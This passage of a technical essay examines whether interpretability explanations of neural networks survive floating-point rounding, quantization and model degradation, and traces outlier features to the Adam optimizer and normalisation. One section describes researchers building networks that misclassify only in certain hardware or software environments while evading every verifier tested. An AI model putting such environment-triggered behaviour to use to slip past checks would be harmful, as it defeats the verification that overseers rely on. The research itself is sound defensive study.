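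Backpropagation, the usual way to train a network, can't make use of this threshold because it computes derivatives from the equations, which don't include it. OpenAI instead used evolution strategies, which perturb the weights at random, run the network and move the weights towards the perturbations that scored best. This method needs only the program's actual outputs. When trained by backpropagation, OpenAI's linear network classified 94% of the training images and 92% of the test images correctly. With evolution strategies and tiny activations, it got more than 99% and 96.7% right, respectively.

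An analyst could have multiplied the second network's three weight matrices together to get a single table of 784 by 10 numbers, which lists how much each pixel counts towards each digit. The table would be wrong about the program, which computes a function that no such table can express, even though the explanation looks complete and its derivation contains no mistake. With denormals switched on, the same weights should give a very nearly linear function and the table would be about right, so whether the explanation is true depends on a compiler setting.

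That is enough to refute the claim that a purely mathematical account of a network must be true of the network we run. It is much less clear whether anything similar happens in models people use. OpenAI scaled its network's activations to be near the smallest normal FP32 number, and ordinary activations are dozens of orders of magnitude larger. Gradients don't reflect this threshold, so a network trained with them could come to rely on it only by accident. OpenAI also reported no result for evolution strategies on the same network at its ordinary scale, which would have been the cleanest control for the change of training method. The effect might be more likely in FP16, whose smallest normal number is about 0.00006, but BF16 has the same range as FP32.

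A defender of high-level explanations can also point out that underflow serves the same function in this network as ReLU does in others, so an explanation in terms of thresholds and digit shapes could be true of both kinds of network. But nobody could find that explanation by analysing the weights as a linear map.

### What rounded networks can represent

Rounding can also act as a nonlinear function on numbers of ordinary size. In BF16, adding 100 to a number and then subtracting 100 turns 0.2 into 0 and 0.3 into 0.5, because the BF16 values near 100 are 0.5 apart. Two operations that would cancel in real arithmetic therefore produce a step function.

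Over the real numbers, a network without nonlinear functions can only compute a linear map plus a constant. In *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove that this limit doesn't hold in floating-point arithmetic. For any function, some network of this kind exactly reproduces the function's rounded values on inputs between −1 and 1. The result holds for FP16, BF16 and FP32. It also implies that programs consisting only of floating-point additions and multiplications, with no branches or loops, can simulate every floating-point program that halts, provided that the inputs are finite. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

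Their paper also contains a small example that looks much more like a circuit. Earlier proofs had used the subnetwork

μ(x, y) = ½ [ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x)],

which returns the smaller of x and y. For x = 3 and y = 2 it gives ½(5 − 0 − 1 − 0) = 2. An interpretability researcher who found these four units in a trained model could label them "minimum" and prove the label correct. Hwang and colleagues point out that the proof breaks under rounding. With x = 100 and y = 0.2 in BF16, both x + y and x − y round to 100, and the subnetwork returns 0 instead of 0.2. The label is right when the inputs are of similar size and wrong when one is much larger than the other.

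Hwang and colleagues assumed a fixed order of additions and perfectly rounded activation functions, but both the order and the software for those functions vary between systems. Four numbers can be grouped into pairwise additions in 15 ways, and ten numbers in more than 34 million. In *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026) drop both assumptions and prove that, whichever order a system uses, networks can still represent every function between the floating-point inputs and outputs in question. The result covers implementations of common activation functions such as ReLU, GELU and tanh. The main requirement is that the first layer be able to distinguish every pair of different inputs. Cosine does not meet this requirement in various formats, even when perfectly rounded.

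This is more reassuring about what networks can do in general than about any particular network. For each order, some weights can compute the desired function, but the weights we have may compute different functions under different orders.

Rounding can also undermine explanations based on symmetry. In a transformer without positional encoding, the extra input that marks each token's place, shuffling the tokens should only shuffle the outputs. *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* (Park, Park and Hwang, 2026) shows that floating-point transformers can violate this symmetry, and that they can represent every function that has it only when the sequence length is bounded. The violation is possible because attention adds up contributions from different tokens, and a rounded sum can depend on the order of addition. We have already seen 100, 0.2 and 0.2 add up to 100 in one order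 and 100.5 in another. An explanation that ruled out any dependence on word order because the architecture has no access to it would therefore be wrong in principle, though the dependence could be tiny.

### How rounding error grows through a transformer

So far the errors have come from a single step. In a deep network, each layer adds some rounding error of its own and also stretches or shrinks the error that reaches it. For simple feed-forward networks, Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, writes the worst case as

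D_ℓ = α_ℓ D_(ℓ−1) + β_ℓ,

where D_ℓ bounds the error after layer ℓ, α_ℓ is the most that the layer can stretch an incoming error, and β_ℓ is the new error. Suppose every layer adds 0.001. If each layer can double what it receives, the bound after ten layers is about 1.02. If each layer halves it, the bound never exceeds 0.002.

Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Error Analysis of Large Language Models*, prove a bound for a transformer with one attention head per layer, and it grows exponentially with depth. The part they consider most important comes from the comparison between tokens. An attention head uses a query matrix W_q and a key matrix W_k to score how relevant each token is to another. For L identical layers and activations with d entries, the bound grows as

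(1 + 4√d · σ_max(|W_k|ᵀ|W_q|) · σ_max(W_kᵀW_q) / σ_min(W_kᵀW_q))^L.

Here σ_max and σ_min are the largest and smallest factors by which a matrix can stretch a vector, and the bars mean the absolute value of each entry. The error can therefore grow quickly if the product of the two matrices is large or stretches some directions far more than others.

The formula is useless for prediction. With d = 20, 40 layers, a first σ_max of 1 and a ratio of 10, it gives about 10⁹⁰. Budzinskiy and colleagues say they overestimate the base generously, so they also simulated the process. They built 40 identical layers with random weights, rounded the intermediate values to a fixed number of digits, and repeated this for 5,000 random initialisations. The average relative error did grow almost exponentially with depth, but the median was orders of magnitude lower, so a small number of very bad cases accounted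 for most of the average. When they scaled up the product of the key and query matrices, the error grew roughly in proportion to the scale with 10 layers and roughly with its square with 20 layers.

Numerical error also depends on the architecture. Standard layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector from each entry. If an entry is close to the average, the subtraction cancels most of its digits and the relative error grows sharply. RMS normalisation, a variant used in the LLaMA models, skips the subtraction. It at most roughly doubles the relative error in its input and adds some of its own. Two models with the same circuit could therefore differ in how accurately they compute it.

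The simulation used tiny random networks and only one numerical precision, so it doesn't show how large the error is in a real model. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) studies language models and describes a similar split. In the early layers, a small perturbation either grows rapidly or dies out completely. Perturbations below a threshold that depends on the input vanish, and the output stays constant. Above the threshold, rounding errors dominate and outputs diverge, until the differences between inputs are large enough to outweigh the noise. If a researcher changes an activation very slightly to see the effect, the change could fall in this noisy middle range, and the researcher would be measuring rounding error.

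*Algorithms and data structures for automatic precision estimation of neural networks* (Netay, 2025) describes software that runs alongside PyTorch and counts how many bits of each value are exact. Netay applied it to a small image classifier trained on MNIST in batches of 60. FP32 carries about seven decimal digits, but in a stretch of 11 consecutive batches the loss never had more than three exact digits, and in two of those batches it had none. In those two batches the network still classified 56 and 51 of the 60 images correctly.

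Netay concludes that the gradients from such batches are meaningless and that training should discard them. That may be too strong, since the network reached about 90% training accuracy with them included. A guaranteed count has to allow for the worst accumulation of errors, so it may also understate the true precision, and rerunning the batches in FP64 would show by how much. Another of his experiments gives stronger evidence. When he trained small networks to fit simple curves, the precision of the loss began to fall before the loss jumped, which made the jump predictable. Explaining the jump by the shape of the loss function alone would leave out a probable cause. Netay calls a network whose program departs from its equations a "double black box", since we would have to understand both the equations and the departure.

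### Guarantees for the equations and for the program

The gap matters most for claims that are supposed to hold without exception, such as robustness guarantees. A verifier tries to prove that a classifier gives the same answer for every input within a distance ε of a given one. One method that takes little compute uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the winning class's lead over any rival can shrink as the input changes. If the lead is 2, L is 5 and ε is 0.3, the lead can shrink by at most 1.5, so the answer can't change.

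The rounded program has no valid Lipschitz constant, because rounding can make two outputs differ by a fixed amount however close their inputs are. In BF16, 100 + 0.25 gives 100. The next BF16 number after 0.25 is about 0.252, and 100 + 0.252 gives 100.5. The inputs differ by about 0.002 and the outputs by 0.5, although in real arithmetic the two differences would be equal.

Murray tested whether the method's built-in caution makes up for this in practice. On three FP32 image classifiers, he ran a certifier that other researchers had formally verified and that does its own calculations without rounding. It issued false certificates for all three. The inputs that refuted them were extremely close to the certified ones, about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ away. The distances were larger in coarser formats, at about 0.0004 to 0.009 in FP16.

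Two other papers describe the problem as general. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that the discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that verifiers produce, and that this has led to calls to verify the code that actually runs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls the discrepancy the implementation gap and notes that it can also cause false alarms, in which a verifier working with real numbers reports a dangerous input that is harmless in the floating-point version.

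Szász and colleagues stress that more exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't solve this, because it only makes the verifier more exact about the theoretical network. Many verifiers already account for rounding in their own calculations by carrying an interval through the network and widening it at each step so that it always contains the exact result. Szász and colleagues prove that an interval computed with one order of additions can miss the result that the deployed program gets with another order. They suspect but don't prove that finding the order that produces the most extreme result is intractable in general.

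They also tested how much damage someone who controlled the weights could do by exploiting this. They built networks that classified digits normally in some environments and almost always wrongly in others that differed in precision, software library, processor or batch size. None of the verifiers they tried detected every such network. They offer no verifier that would, and expect that a workable one would have to assume a lot about the deployment environment, ideally that it always adds numbers in the same known order.

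The same problem arises in interpretability when explanations are turned into proofs. In Filan's interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross, a researcher in software verification and interpretability, describes turning a mechanistic explanation into a theorem that bounds how far a model's behaviour can differ from the claimed behaviour. The first test case was a one-layer transformer that picks the largest of several numbers. The crudest proof runs the model on every possible input and records each floating-point operation. With four numbers, this takes about a minute. With 20, Gross estimates, it would take roughly as long as training GPT-4.

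The crude proof applies to the program itself, at least in the environment where somebody ran it. A compact proof saves time by using the weight matrices instead of individual runs. If it uses real arithmetic, it covers only the equations, and it needs a separate bound on rounding error to cover the program. Murray's own remedy is such a bound. He keeps the real-number constant L and subtracts from the lead the largest change that rounding could have caused. On FP32 models, few certificates were lost this way, except on one of the image datasets, but in FP16 the bound grew too large to be useful.

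### Worst cases and ordinary inputs

Researchers had to induce most of these failures deliberately. OpenAI chose a scaling factor of 2¹²⁵, Szász and colleagues built networks to mislead verifiers, and Murray found false certificates for inputs that his search had placed right beside a decision boundary. When Murray used ordinary test images and the distances that researchers normally use (0.3, 0.25 and 0.141 for the three models), his search found no false certificates. The search can miss cases, but the result fits the low median error that Budzinskiy and colleagues found. A defender of high-level explanations can reasonably argue that worst-case analysis shows what could go wrong, and that the equations are an excellent guide on typical inputs.

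I think this reply is right about FP32 but much less secure at lower precision. Murray's distances grew by a factor of several thousand between FP32 and FP16, roughly in line with the rounding error. BF16 has eight times the rounding error of FP16, so if the trend continued, the largest distances would reach around 0.07, half the smallest standard distance. This extrapolates from small image classifiers to a format that Murray didn't test. But language models commonly run in 16 bits or fewer, where harm can arise without anyone engineering it. Rounding to six bits damaged many of the features that Duan tracked, and rounding in the softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities, can keep small networks from generalising.

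Budzinskiy and colleagues point out that training runs a network so many times that large errors can turn up regularly, even if they are rare in any single run. The same could happen in a deployed language model, which runs once for every token it generates.

Murray's more basic objection is that a certifier that works in real arithmetic does not account for rounding errors, so it can't distinguish models with tiny rounding errors from models with large ones. He altered the weights of his naturally trained classifiers to magnify the rounding errors. The altered models were almost as accurate, and the certifier's calculations came out nearly the same, but it now falsely certified ordinary test images at the standard distances. The certificates for the natural models were sound in practice because those models' rounding errors happened to be tiny.

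How much this should worry an interpretability researcher depends on her claim. If she claims that the model usually identifies the state first on prompts like the Dallas one, an occasional rounding failure barely matters, and she can check the claim on a sample of ordinary prompts in the deployed format. But a single exception refutes a claim that a certain component never affects the output, or that no input triggers some hidden behaviour, and testing typical inputs provides no evidence that such an exception doesn't exist.

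## The case that an explanation holds only to a stated precision

On a third view, people can't judge whether an explanation holds under new arithmetic until they say how exact it has to be and what they want it for. The claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku usually identifies Texas before it answers "Austin" could survive a change to INT4 if "usually" means 70% of the time, but fail if it means 95%. Explanations need a stated precision even if the arithmetic never changes, because no explanation of a large network is exact.

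*Dmitry's Koan* (Vaintrob, 2025) summarizes the view in one sentence: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." A colleague named this objection after Vaintrob, an interpretability researcher, because he had raised it so often at one conference.

### Too coarse and too fine

Vaintrob begins with two silly extremes. The first involves an n-gram model, a table that predicts each token from the few before it. Researchers score language models by their loss, the average of −log p over a text, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A model that guesses evenly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8. According to Vaintrob, a table of sequences of up to three or four tokens accounts for almost all of the difference in loss between an untrained network and a Llama model with 80 billion parameters. Yet the table predicts text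 worse than GPT-1, OpenAI's first language model, and nobody would say that it explains Llama.

The percentage of loss recovered is misleading because it is measured from the loss of an untrained network, which predicts about as well as uniform guessing. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, and an explanation run in its place has a loss of 3. Uniform guessing has a loss of 10.8, so the explanation recovers 7.8 of the 8.8 points between guessing and the model, or 89%. But it typically gives the right token a probability of 5%, while the model gives it 13.5%.

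The other extreme is an explanation that accounts for all the noise the network picked up in training. Vaintrob thinks we should distrust an explanation that leaves no room for imprecision, and he lists four sources of it. The data are noisy, since photographs have artefacts and labels contain mistakes. The training set is a finite sample of the possible data. Training depends on random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the batches. A network can often only approximate the function that a researcher attributes to it. A ReLU network, for example, computes a piecewise linear function, so it can't match a curve exactly.

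His warning about the four items on the list also applies to rounding, which he leaves out. Researchers sometimes model one source of error carefully and forget that another may be larger. If a circuit already misses 5% of the behaviour it is meant to explain, a rounding error of 0.1% barely affects the case for or against it.

### Which behaviours to explain

If the right precision were set by asking for an explanation of everything that lowers the loss, the explanation would have to cover memorised training examples, because memorising even one lowers the loss. Networks have room to memorise many. Vaintrob cites evidence that each unused direction in the weights can store about one example. If a digit classifier needs only 10% of its parameters to do its job, the other 90% could hold memorised examples of confusing digits.

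Counting only what helps on new text excludes the purest memorisation. It doesn't exclude a circuit that recalls one line of niche fan fiction, because fans may have posted the line often enough for it to appear in both the training and test text. Circuits vary continuously in generality between that one and one that handles Python comments. Vaintrob therefore wants an explanation to aim for a chosen degree of generality, with loss on test data as a rough stand-in.

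He proposes making the precision adjustable by producing a series of worse versions of the model under study, each with a higher loss. To test a finding at a loss of, say, 2.8, a researcher would repeat the experiment on the version with that loss.

Vaintrob suggests degrading a model by its natural scale, the gap between its loss and that of a much stronger model. If the model's loss is 2.5 and the stronger model's is 2.2, the gap is 0.3, and we would degrade the model to a loss of 2.8. Findings that persist count as general, and those that vanish as closer to memorisation. When readers questioned him in the comments, he said that such scales were much too fine for most current experiments and that he had something far rougher in mind, which leaves the level to the experimenter's judgement.

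### Degrading a model by tempered sampling

Any damage raises the loss, but Vaintrob wants damage that removes the least general behaviour first. He calls this natural degradation, and he borrows the method from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how the loss behaves around a trained network's weights. The sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, works as follows:

1. Start from the trained weights, w*.
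2. Measure the slope of the loss on a small batch of text and move the weights a little way downhill.
3. Pull them slightly back towards w*.
4. Add a small random number to every weight.
5. Repeat many times, and take the weights at the end as the degraded model. If its loss is too low, run the process again at a higher temperature, which lets the noise count for more against the slope.

*Patterning in Practice* (2026), which uses this sampler on a version of Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, writes the distribution it draws from as

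p(w) ∝ exp{ −nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² }.

L is the loss on n examples, β is the inverse temperature, and γ sets the strength of the pull towards w*. *Structural Inference* (2025), which applies the same idea to small language models, explains that the pull is there because sampling from all possible weights would be computationally infeasible.

The sampler moves a weight less when the loss is more sensitive to it, as a model with two weights shows. Suppose that moving the first weight by x raises the loss by 50x², and moving the second by y raises it by only 0.005y². With nβ and γ both set to 1, the first weight typically moves by about 0.1 and the second by about 1. If the model relies on the first weight constantly and uses the second to recall one quotation, it loses the quotation while the first weight barely changes. At a temperature 100 times higher, the first weight moves by about 0.7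 and the model starts to lose useful behaviour as well.

Quantization also degrades a model, and INT8, INT6 and INT4 could similarly serve as increasing levels of degradation. But simple rounding moves each weight by up to half a quantization step, however much the loss depends on that weight. A circuit that disappears at INT4 may therefore be general but sensitive to small changes in its weights.

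The sampler may not work as intended on a language model of realistic size. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports that on Pythia-1B the standard settings move each weight by several times its own size and change the model's predictions. A pull toward the original weights that is strong enough to preserve the predictions outweighs the loss, so the samples reflect only the pull. Vaintrob needs a model that is worse than the original but still close to it, and neither setting produces one.

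Ji and colleagues avoided this problem by disturbing one component at a time, within a region where the predictions held. They followed all 144 attention heads and MLPs through 154 training checkpoints on a bracket-matching task. When a component's causal effect on the task changed, the sensitivity of the predictions to its weights tended to change too (median partial rank correlation of 0.51). This only weakly supports the assumption that disturbing the parts that matter would raise the loss, because most of the agreement came from a trend shared by the whole model.

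### What the degraded model is for

Vaintrob wrote a follow-up the next day, *Why you should try degrading NN behavior in experiments* (2025), in which he conceded that the original post was "trying to do too many things" and made a simpler argument. Every intervention on a network, such as patching or ablation, makes it perform worse. The researcher may have isolated a real circuit imperfectly, or may have combined parts of several circuits into something that only looks like one. To tell the two apart, she can repeat the intervention on degraded versions of the network, which she can make by sampling, adding random noise or using earlier training checkpoints. Ideally, on one of these versions, the intervention still has its effect but no longer lowers performance.

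One reader asked why anyone should build a degraded model when the claim is about the original. Vaintrob answered by analogy with hydrogen, which a physicist can heat until its molecules break up into atoms that can be studied by themselves. A degraded model only helps if it contains some of the original's circuits and few new ones, which he considers likely but doesn't demonstrate.

Another reader doubted that circuits fade cleanly. Some abilities, perhaps including learning from examples in the prompt, may appear only above a certain scale, and an explanation of such an ability would fit well near that scale and badly on either side. Vaintrob largely agreed. Heat can switch off one physical force and leave another alone because the forces operate at temperatures many orders of magnitude apart, but he expects most behaviours in a network to fade more messily, with simple circuits as a possible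 exception. Sampling is also a problem, because two degraded models with the same loss may have lost different circuits.

### Measuring what an explanation misses

Loss compares a model with a text. To find out what an explanation misses about the model, it is better to compare the explanation's predictions with the model's own, and the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) ).

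The sum runs over every possible next token y. Here p(y) is the model's probability for that token, and q(y) is the probability after we replace the model with the explanation, for example by ablating everything outside a circuit. If the model gives 80% to "Austin" and 20% to all other tokens combined, while the circuit gives 60% and 40%, the divergence over these two categories is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Loss can stay the same when the explanation gets worse on some tokens and better on others, but the KL divergence reflects both changes.

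The same measure applies to a change in the weights. Ji and colleagues use it both for disturbed weights and for interventions on components, so that they can compare the two. We could also measure the divergence between a model in FP32 and its INT4 copy. If the circuit's divergence from the model is 0.09 and quantization's is 0.001, the circuit's own errors are the main concern. If the figures are the other way round, a precise explanation of the FP32 model may be a poor one of the INT4 model. (KL divergences don't simply add up, so this compares sizes and guarantees nothing.)

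A fixed tolerance, such as 0.09, becomes more lenient as models improve. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, points out that the same KL divergence probably means that far more structure has been destroyed in GPT-4 than in GPT-2. Much of predicting text is easy, so 5% of GPT-4's circuits might be enough to get the common cases roughly right, while destroying 95% of GPT-2's circuits would probably show much more clearly in its output. Bushnaq prefers to measure how much compute it would take to train a model that performs as well as the explanation. By that standard, he estimated, inserting a single SAE at one layer usually reduced a language model's performance to that of a model trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute.

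Averages also hide rare failures. A mean divergence of 0.001 can come from a tiny discrepancy on every input or from a divergence of 1 on one input in a thousand, and the difference matters a great deal to a researcher looking for hidden behaviour.

### Structureless noise

Some of what an explanation misses may have no short description. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) encountered this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, where they trained 151 transformers to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one attention head, which attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to.

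The head's attention scores form a 64-by-64 table. Almost all of it is a single pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, in which every row is the same rising list. The remainder after subtracting this pattern and a weaker one looks close to random. Gross and colleagues call such leftovers structureless noise. In Filan's interview, Gross recalls that removing everything but the main pattern seemed, if anything, to improve the model's performance.

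A proof has to account for leftover errors even if they are harmless on average. If 100 independent errors are each +0.1 or −0.1, their sum is typically about 1, but it could be 10, and a proof has to allow for 10 unless it can rule that out with little computation. The allowance grows with every further step. When the researchers simplified each of the matrices behind the table separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless.

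| What the proof uses | Operations needed | Guaranteed accuracy | Values left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it runs every input | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | about 2³⁰ |
| The model's separate paths, and that order hardly matters | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% | about 2¹⁴ |
| The full explanation | about 2²¹ | 70.2% | about 2¹³ |
| The full explanation, with a cheaper bound on attention | about 2²¹ | 31.6% | about 2¹² |

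The last column gives an estimate of how many free numbers someone would still need to describe the model if the explanation were right. As the proof relies more on the explanation, it gets shorter and its guarantee gets weaker. Each row pairs an explanation with its precision, as Vaintrob asks, although Gross and colleagues measure accuracy over all inputs and he measures loss.

Like these leftovers, rounding errors are small and mostly patternless and tend to cancel, but worst-case bounds on them grow very large, as Murray's did in FP16. Gross and colleagues handle the difference between floating-point and real numbers in a separate part of their proof. In the interview, Gross also describes noise that researchers can't simply train away because it comes from circuits that are important on other inputs, so what counts as noise depends on the claim. He suggests proving what we can about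 the structured parts and using statistical estimates for the rest, which would give up certainty for a much tighter bound.

### Concessions and a weak point

On this view, those who would ignore implementation are right that an explanation needn't mention rounding if rounding's effect is well below the explanation's own error. Approximate causal abstraction already works this way, using a chosen cutoff. Those who say implementation leaks in are also right that the equations alone can't tell us how large the effect of rounding is. Someone has to bound it or run the program.

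The weakness of this position is that a researcher can choose the precision after seeing the results. If a circuit reproduces 90% of an effect in FP32 and 60% in INT4, she can report that it survives quantization "at a precision of 50%". With a loose enough tolerance, even the n-gram account of Llama survives. Vaintrob's method increases the temptation because it involves looking for a degraded model on which the effect persists. Trying twenty levels of degradation and reporting the one that works is much weaker evidence than succeeding at a level named in advance.

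Stating an explanation's intended use first helps, because it sets the required accuracy before anyone quantizes the model. An explanation meant to predict whether the model will answer "Austin", for example, must be accurate enough to get the top token right. The choice of measure can still be self-serving. Vaintrob admits that loss may not be a good measure. Some models can lower it just by scaling up their largest scores, and fine-tuning, which nearly every deployed chatbot has undergone, shifts it unpredictably.

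Supporters of the three views should expect different results on five matters that experiments can address:

- whether networks that come out of ordinary training depend on the details of their arithmetic, as OpenAI's specially scaled linear network did;
- whether features found at full precision still respond to the same inputs after quantization;
- whether the components that carry out a task in FP32 still do so with fewer bits;
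- whether claims about a model's behaviour hold across number formats and servers;
- whether the analyst's own tools and settings change the explanation.

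## Whether trained networks depend on the details of their arithmetic

OpenAI's linear network could compute with rounding only because the researchers set it up that way. Still, researchers have twice suspected rounding when ordinarily trained networks did something their equations didn't predict. In one case, a few coordinates of the residual stream held very large values, and the evidence now points mostly to the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates. In the other, small networks stopped learning or suddenly lost what they had learned, and rounding was a cause.

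### Coordinates that should be interchangeable

The residual stream is a list of numbers, and nothing in the transformer's equations gives one position in the list a special role. Every component reads the stream through one weight matrix and writes to it through another. Suppose we rotate the stream's coordinates and adjust every matrix that reads or writes to match. Apart from a small effect of normalisation, the network computes the same function as before. Training therefore has no obvious reason to store a concept in one coordinate rather than spread it over all of them. If some coordinates carry special meaning anyway, researchers say that the model has a privileged basis. (MLP neurons are different, because a function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately and a rotation would change the result.)

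Real models have special coordinates. *BERT Busters* (2021) reports that disabling a few "outlier dimensions" in BERT, an early Google language model, badly disrupts it, although this changes less than 0.0001% of the parameters. Tim Dettmers, a researcher who works on quantization, later found coordinates in large transformers with values up to 20 times larger than any other. Storing features in random directions shouldn't produce such outliers, because in a stream with 1,280 coordinates, a feature of size 100 would typically add only about 100/√1280, or 2.8, to each.

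Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter Anthropic model whose residual stream has 1,280 coordinates. They first counted any value above 6 in magnitude as an outlier. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates produced at least one outlier.

The cutoff of 6 is arbitrary, so they also used kurtosis, which measures how much extreme values dominate a set of numbers. It is the average fourth power of the numbers' distances from their mean, divided by the square of the average squared distance. They computed it across the 1,280 coordinates of each token's vector, then averaged the results over many tokens.

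The neutral value of kurtosis is 3. A standard way to choose a random direction is to draw each coordinate from a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, and rescale the result. If each feature points in a random direction, it contributes Gaussian values to the coordinates, and their sum is also Gaussian, with a kurtosis of 3. A single outlier can raise the kurtosis a great deal. If 1,279 coordinates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the last one equals 20, the kurtosis is about 74.

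A kurtosis above 3 therefore indicates a privileged basis. A kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule one out, since the features' activations could be Gaussian, but that would be unlikely if most features are inactive most of the time, as Elhage and colleagues expect. In their model, the kurtosis was far above 3, and it fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation to the same activations.

### Testing normalisation and rounding

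One possible cause of the outliers was layer normalisation, because it subtracts the average and scales each coordinate separately, and both operations depend on the choice of coordinates. Elhage and colleagues instead trained a model with RMS normalisation and a single shared scale, which gives the same result in any rotated coordinates. The model performed as well as the original, and its outliers were, if anything, slightly more extreme.

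Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, and Alex Silverstein had suggested rounding as another cause. Suppose the stream has to hold a feature of size 100 and another that adds only 0.005 to some coordinates. If the large feature has a coordinate to itself, the small one is preserved in the others. If the large feature is spread out, most coordinates hold values around 2.8, where neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.016 apart, so adding 0.005 changes nothing. A network that kept its large features in separate coordinates would lose less information, so training might favour that arrangement.

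To test this, Elhage and colleagues built random rotations into the weights of the trained RMS model. In exact arithmetic, the rotated model computes the same function, so any change in its loss must come from rounding. The rotations raised the loss on average, but only slightly compared with the baseline of about 3.02 nats (the unit of a loss computed with natural logarithms). Changing the random seed used to initialise the model had a much larger effect.

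This result covers the finished model, but rounding could also have affected the gradients during training. To test this, Elhage and colleagues trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the components. In the "shared rotation" model, all components used one set of coordinates and the stream used another. In the "independent rotations" model, each read and write had its own rotation, so no two layers shared coordinates. Both models reached the same loss as the ordinary one, which would be surprising if networks needed particular coordinates to protect small features from rounding.

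The location of the outliers was even more informative. In both models, the kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3. The network adds large and small contributions together in the stream, so the outliers should have appeared there if they were a defence against rounding in those sums. In the shared-rotation model, they appeared in the coordinates in which the components did their computation, and they were about as extreme as in the ordinary model. In the independent-rotations model, the kurtosis deviated only slightly from 3, mostly in early layers. The layers seem to produce the large outliers together, by working in the same coordinates.

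Elhage and colleagues consider this strong evidence that rounding is not the cause, though "not completely airtight". By elimination, they provisionally attribute the effect to Adam, the optimizer they used to train the model.

### Why Adam favours some coordinates

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, m for the gradient and v for its square. It changes the weight by

η · m / (√v + ε),

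where η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, usually 10⁻⁸. A weight with small but steady gradients therefore moves about as far as a weight with large ones.

This makes the result depend on the coordinates. For two weights with a gradient of (1, 0.1), stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the first weight ten times as far as the second, while Adam's first step moves both equally far. If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes about (0.64, 0.78), and Adam moves equally far along both new axes. In the original coordinates, that step changes only the first weight. SGD moves the weights in the same direction whichever coordinates we use. Adam would behave this way even if computers could store real numbers exactly, so the effect comes from the algorithm and not from rounding.

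In a later experiment, two researchers trained a 12-million-parameter language model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD, until both versions reached the same loss. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps. According to the summary in *S2D* (2026), a paper on making models easier to quantize, the excess kurtosis (the kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed much lower with SGD. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) reports that, in small models, changing the attention function and replacing Adam with SGD eliminated the extremely large residual vectors that build up at certain tokens. The proposed explanation is that Adam turns a shrinking gradient into updates of constant size, so a value that should gradually stop changing keeps growing.

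Since SGD is too slow for large language models, other researchers kept Adam's method but changed the coordinates it works in. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduces OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before computing the running averages, and reports that this nearly eliminates the outliers. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (2024), He, Noci and colleagues tested SOAP, an optimizer that computes a suitable rotation during training. They also designed a transformer block without the usual normalisation layers, and trained 125-million-parameter models on about 12 billion tokens. The table compares runs with the same learning rate and ε.

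| Transformer block | Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity in FP16/FP32 | Perplexity in INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | AdamW | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| Standard | SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 |
| Without normalisation layers | AdamW | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.60 |
| Without normalisation layers | SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

AdamW is Adam with weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. Unlike Elhage and colleagues, He and colleagues average each coordinate's activations over many inputs before computing kurtosis. The lowest possible value on their measure is 1.

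The standard model trained with AdamW was almost as good as the others until He and colleagues rounded its weights and activations to eight bits, which nearly quadrupled its perplexity. Outliers are the likely reason, because a few huge values make the rounding steps coarser for all the rest. Nothing suggests that the model had learned to compute with rounding errors, but the choice of optimizer strongly affected how much damage rounding did.

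The results also suggest that Adam alone doesn't cause the outliers. Every normalisation layer that He and colleagues tried led to outliers, including some without trainable parameters. Removing the layers greatly reduced the outliers, even with AdamW. Elhage and colleagues had changed the normalisation but not removed it, so their experiment couldn't have detected this effect. He and colleagues conclude that extreme outliers come from the interaction between normalisation and Adam's separate scaling of each weight. They found the same pattern at 7 billion parameters, where the average kurtosis passed 600 in a standard model but stayed below 10 without the normalisation layers. A larger ε also reduced the outliers in that model, but made training noticeably slower.

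### What the outliers mean for explanations

Deleting outliers damages the model even though they are a side effect of training, because deleting a coordinate destroys whatever information it holds. A rotation moves that information elsewhere. *S2D* similarly distinguishes the directions in a model, which encode something meaningful, from their extreme magnitudes, which are mostly artefacts of the optimizer.

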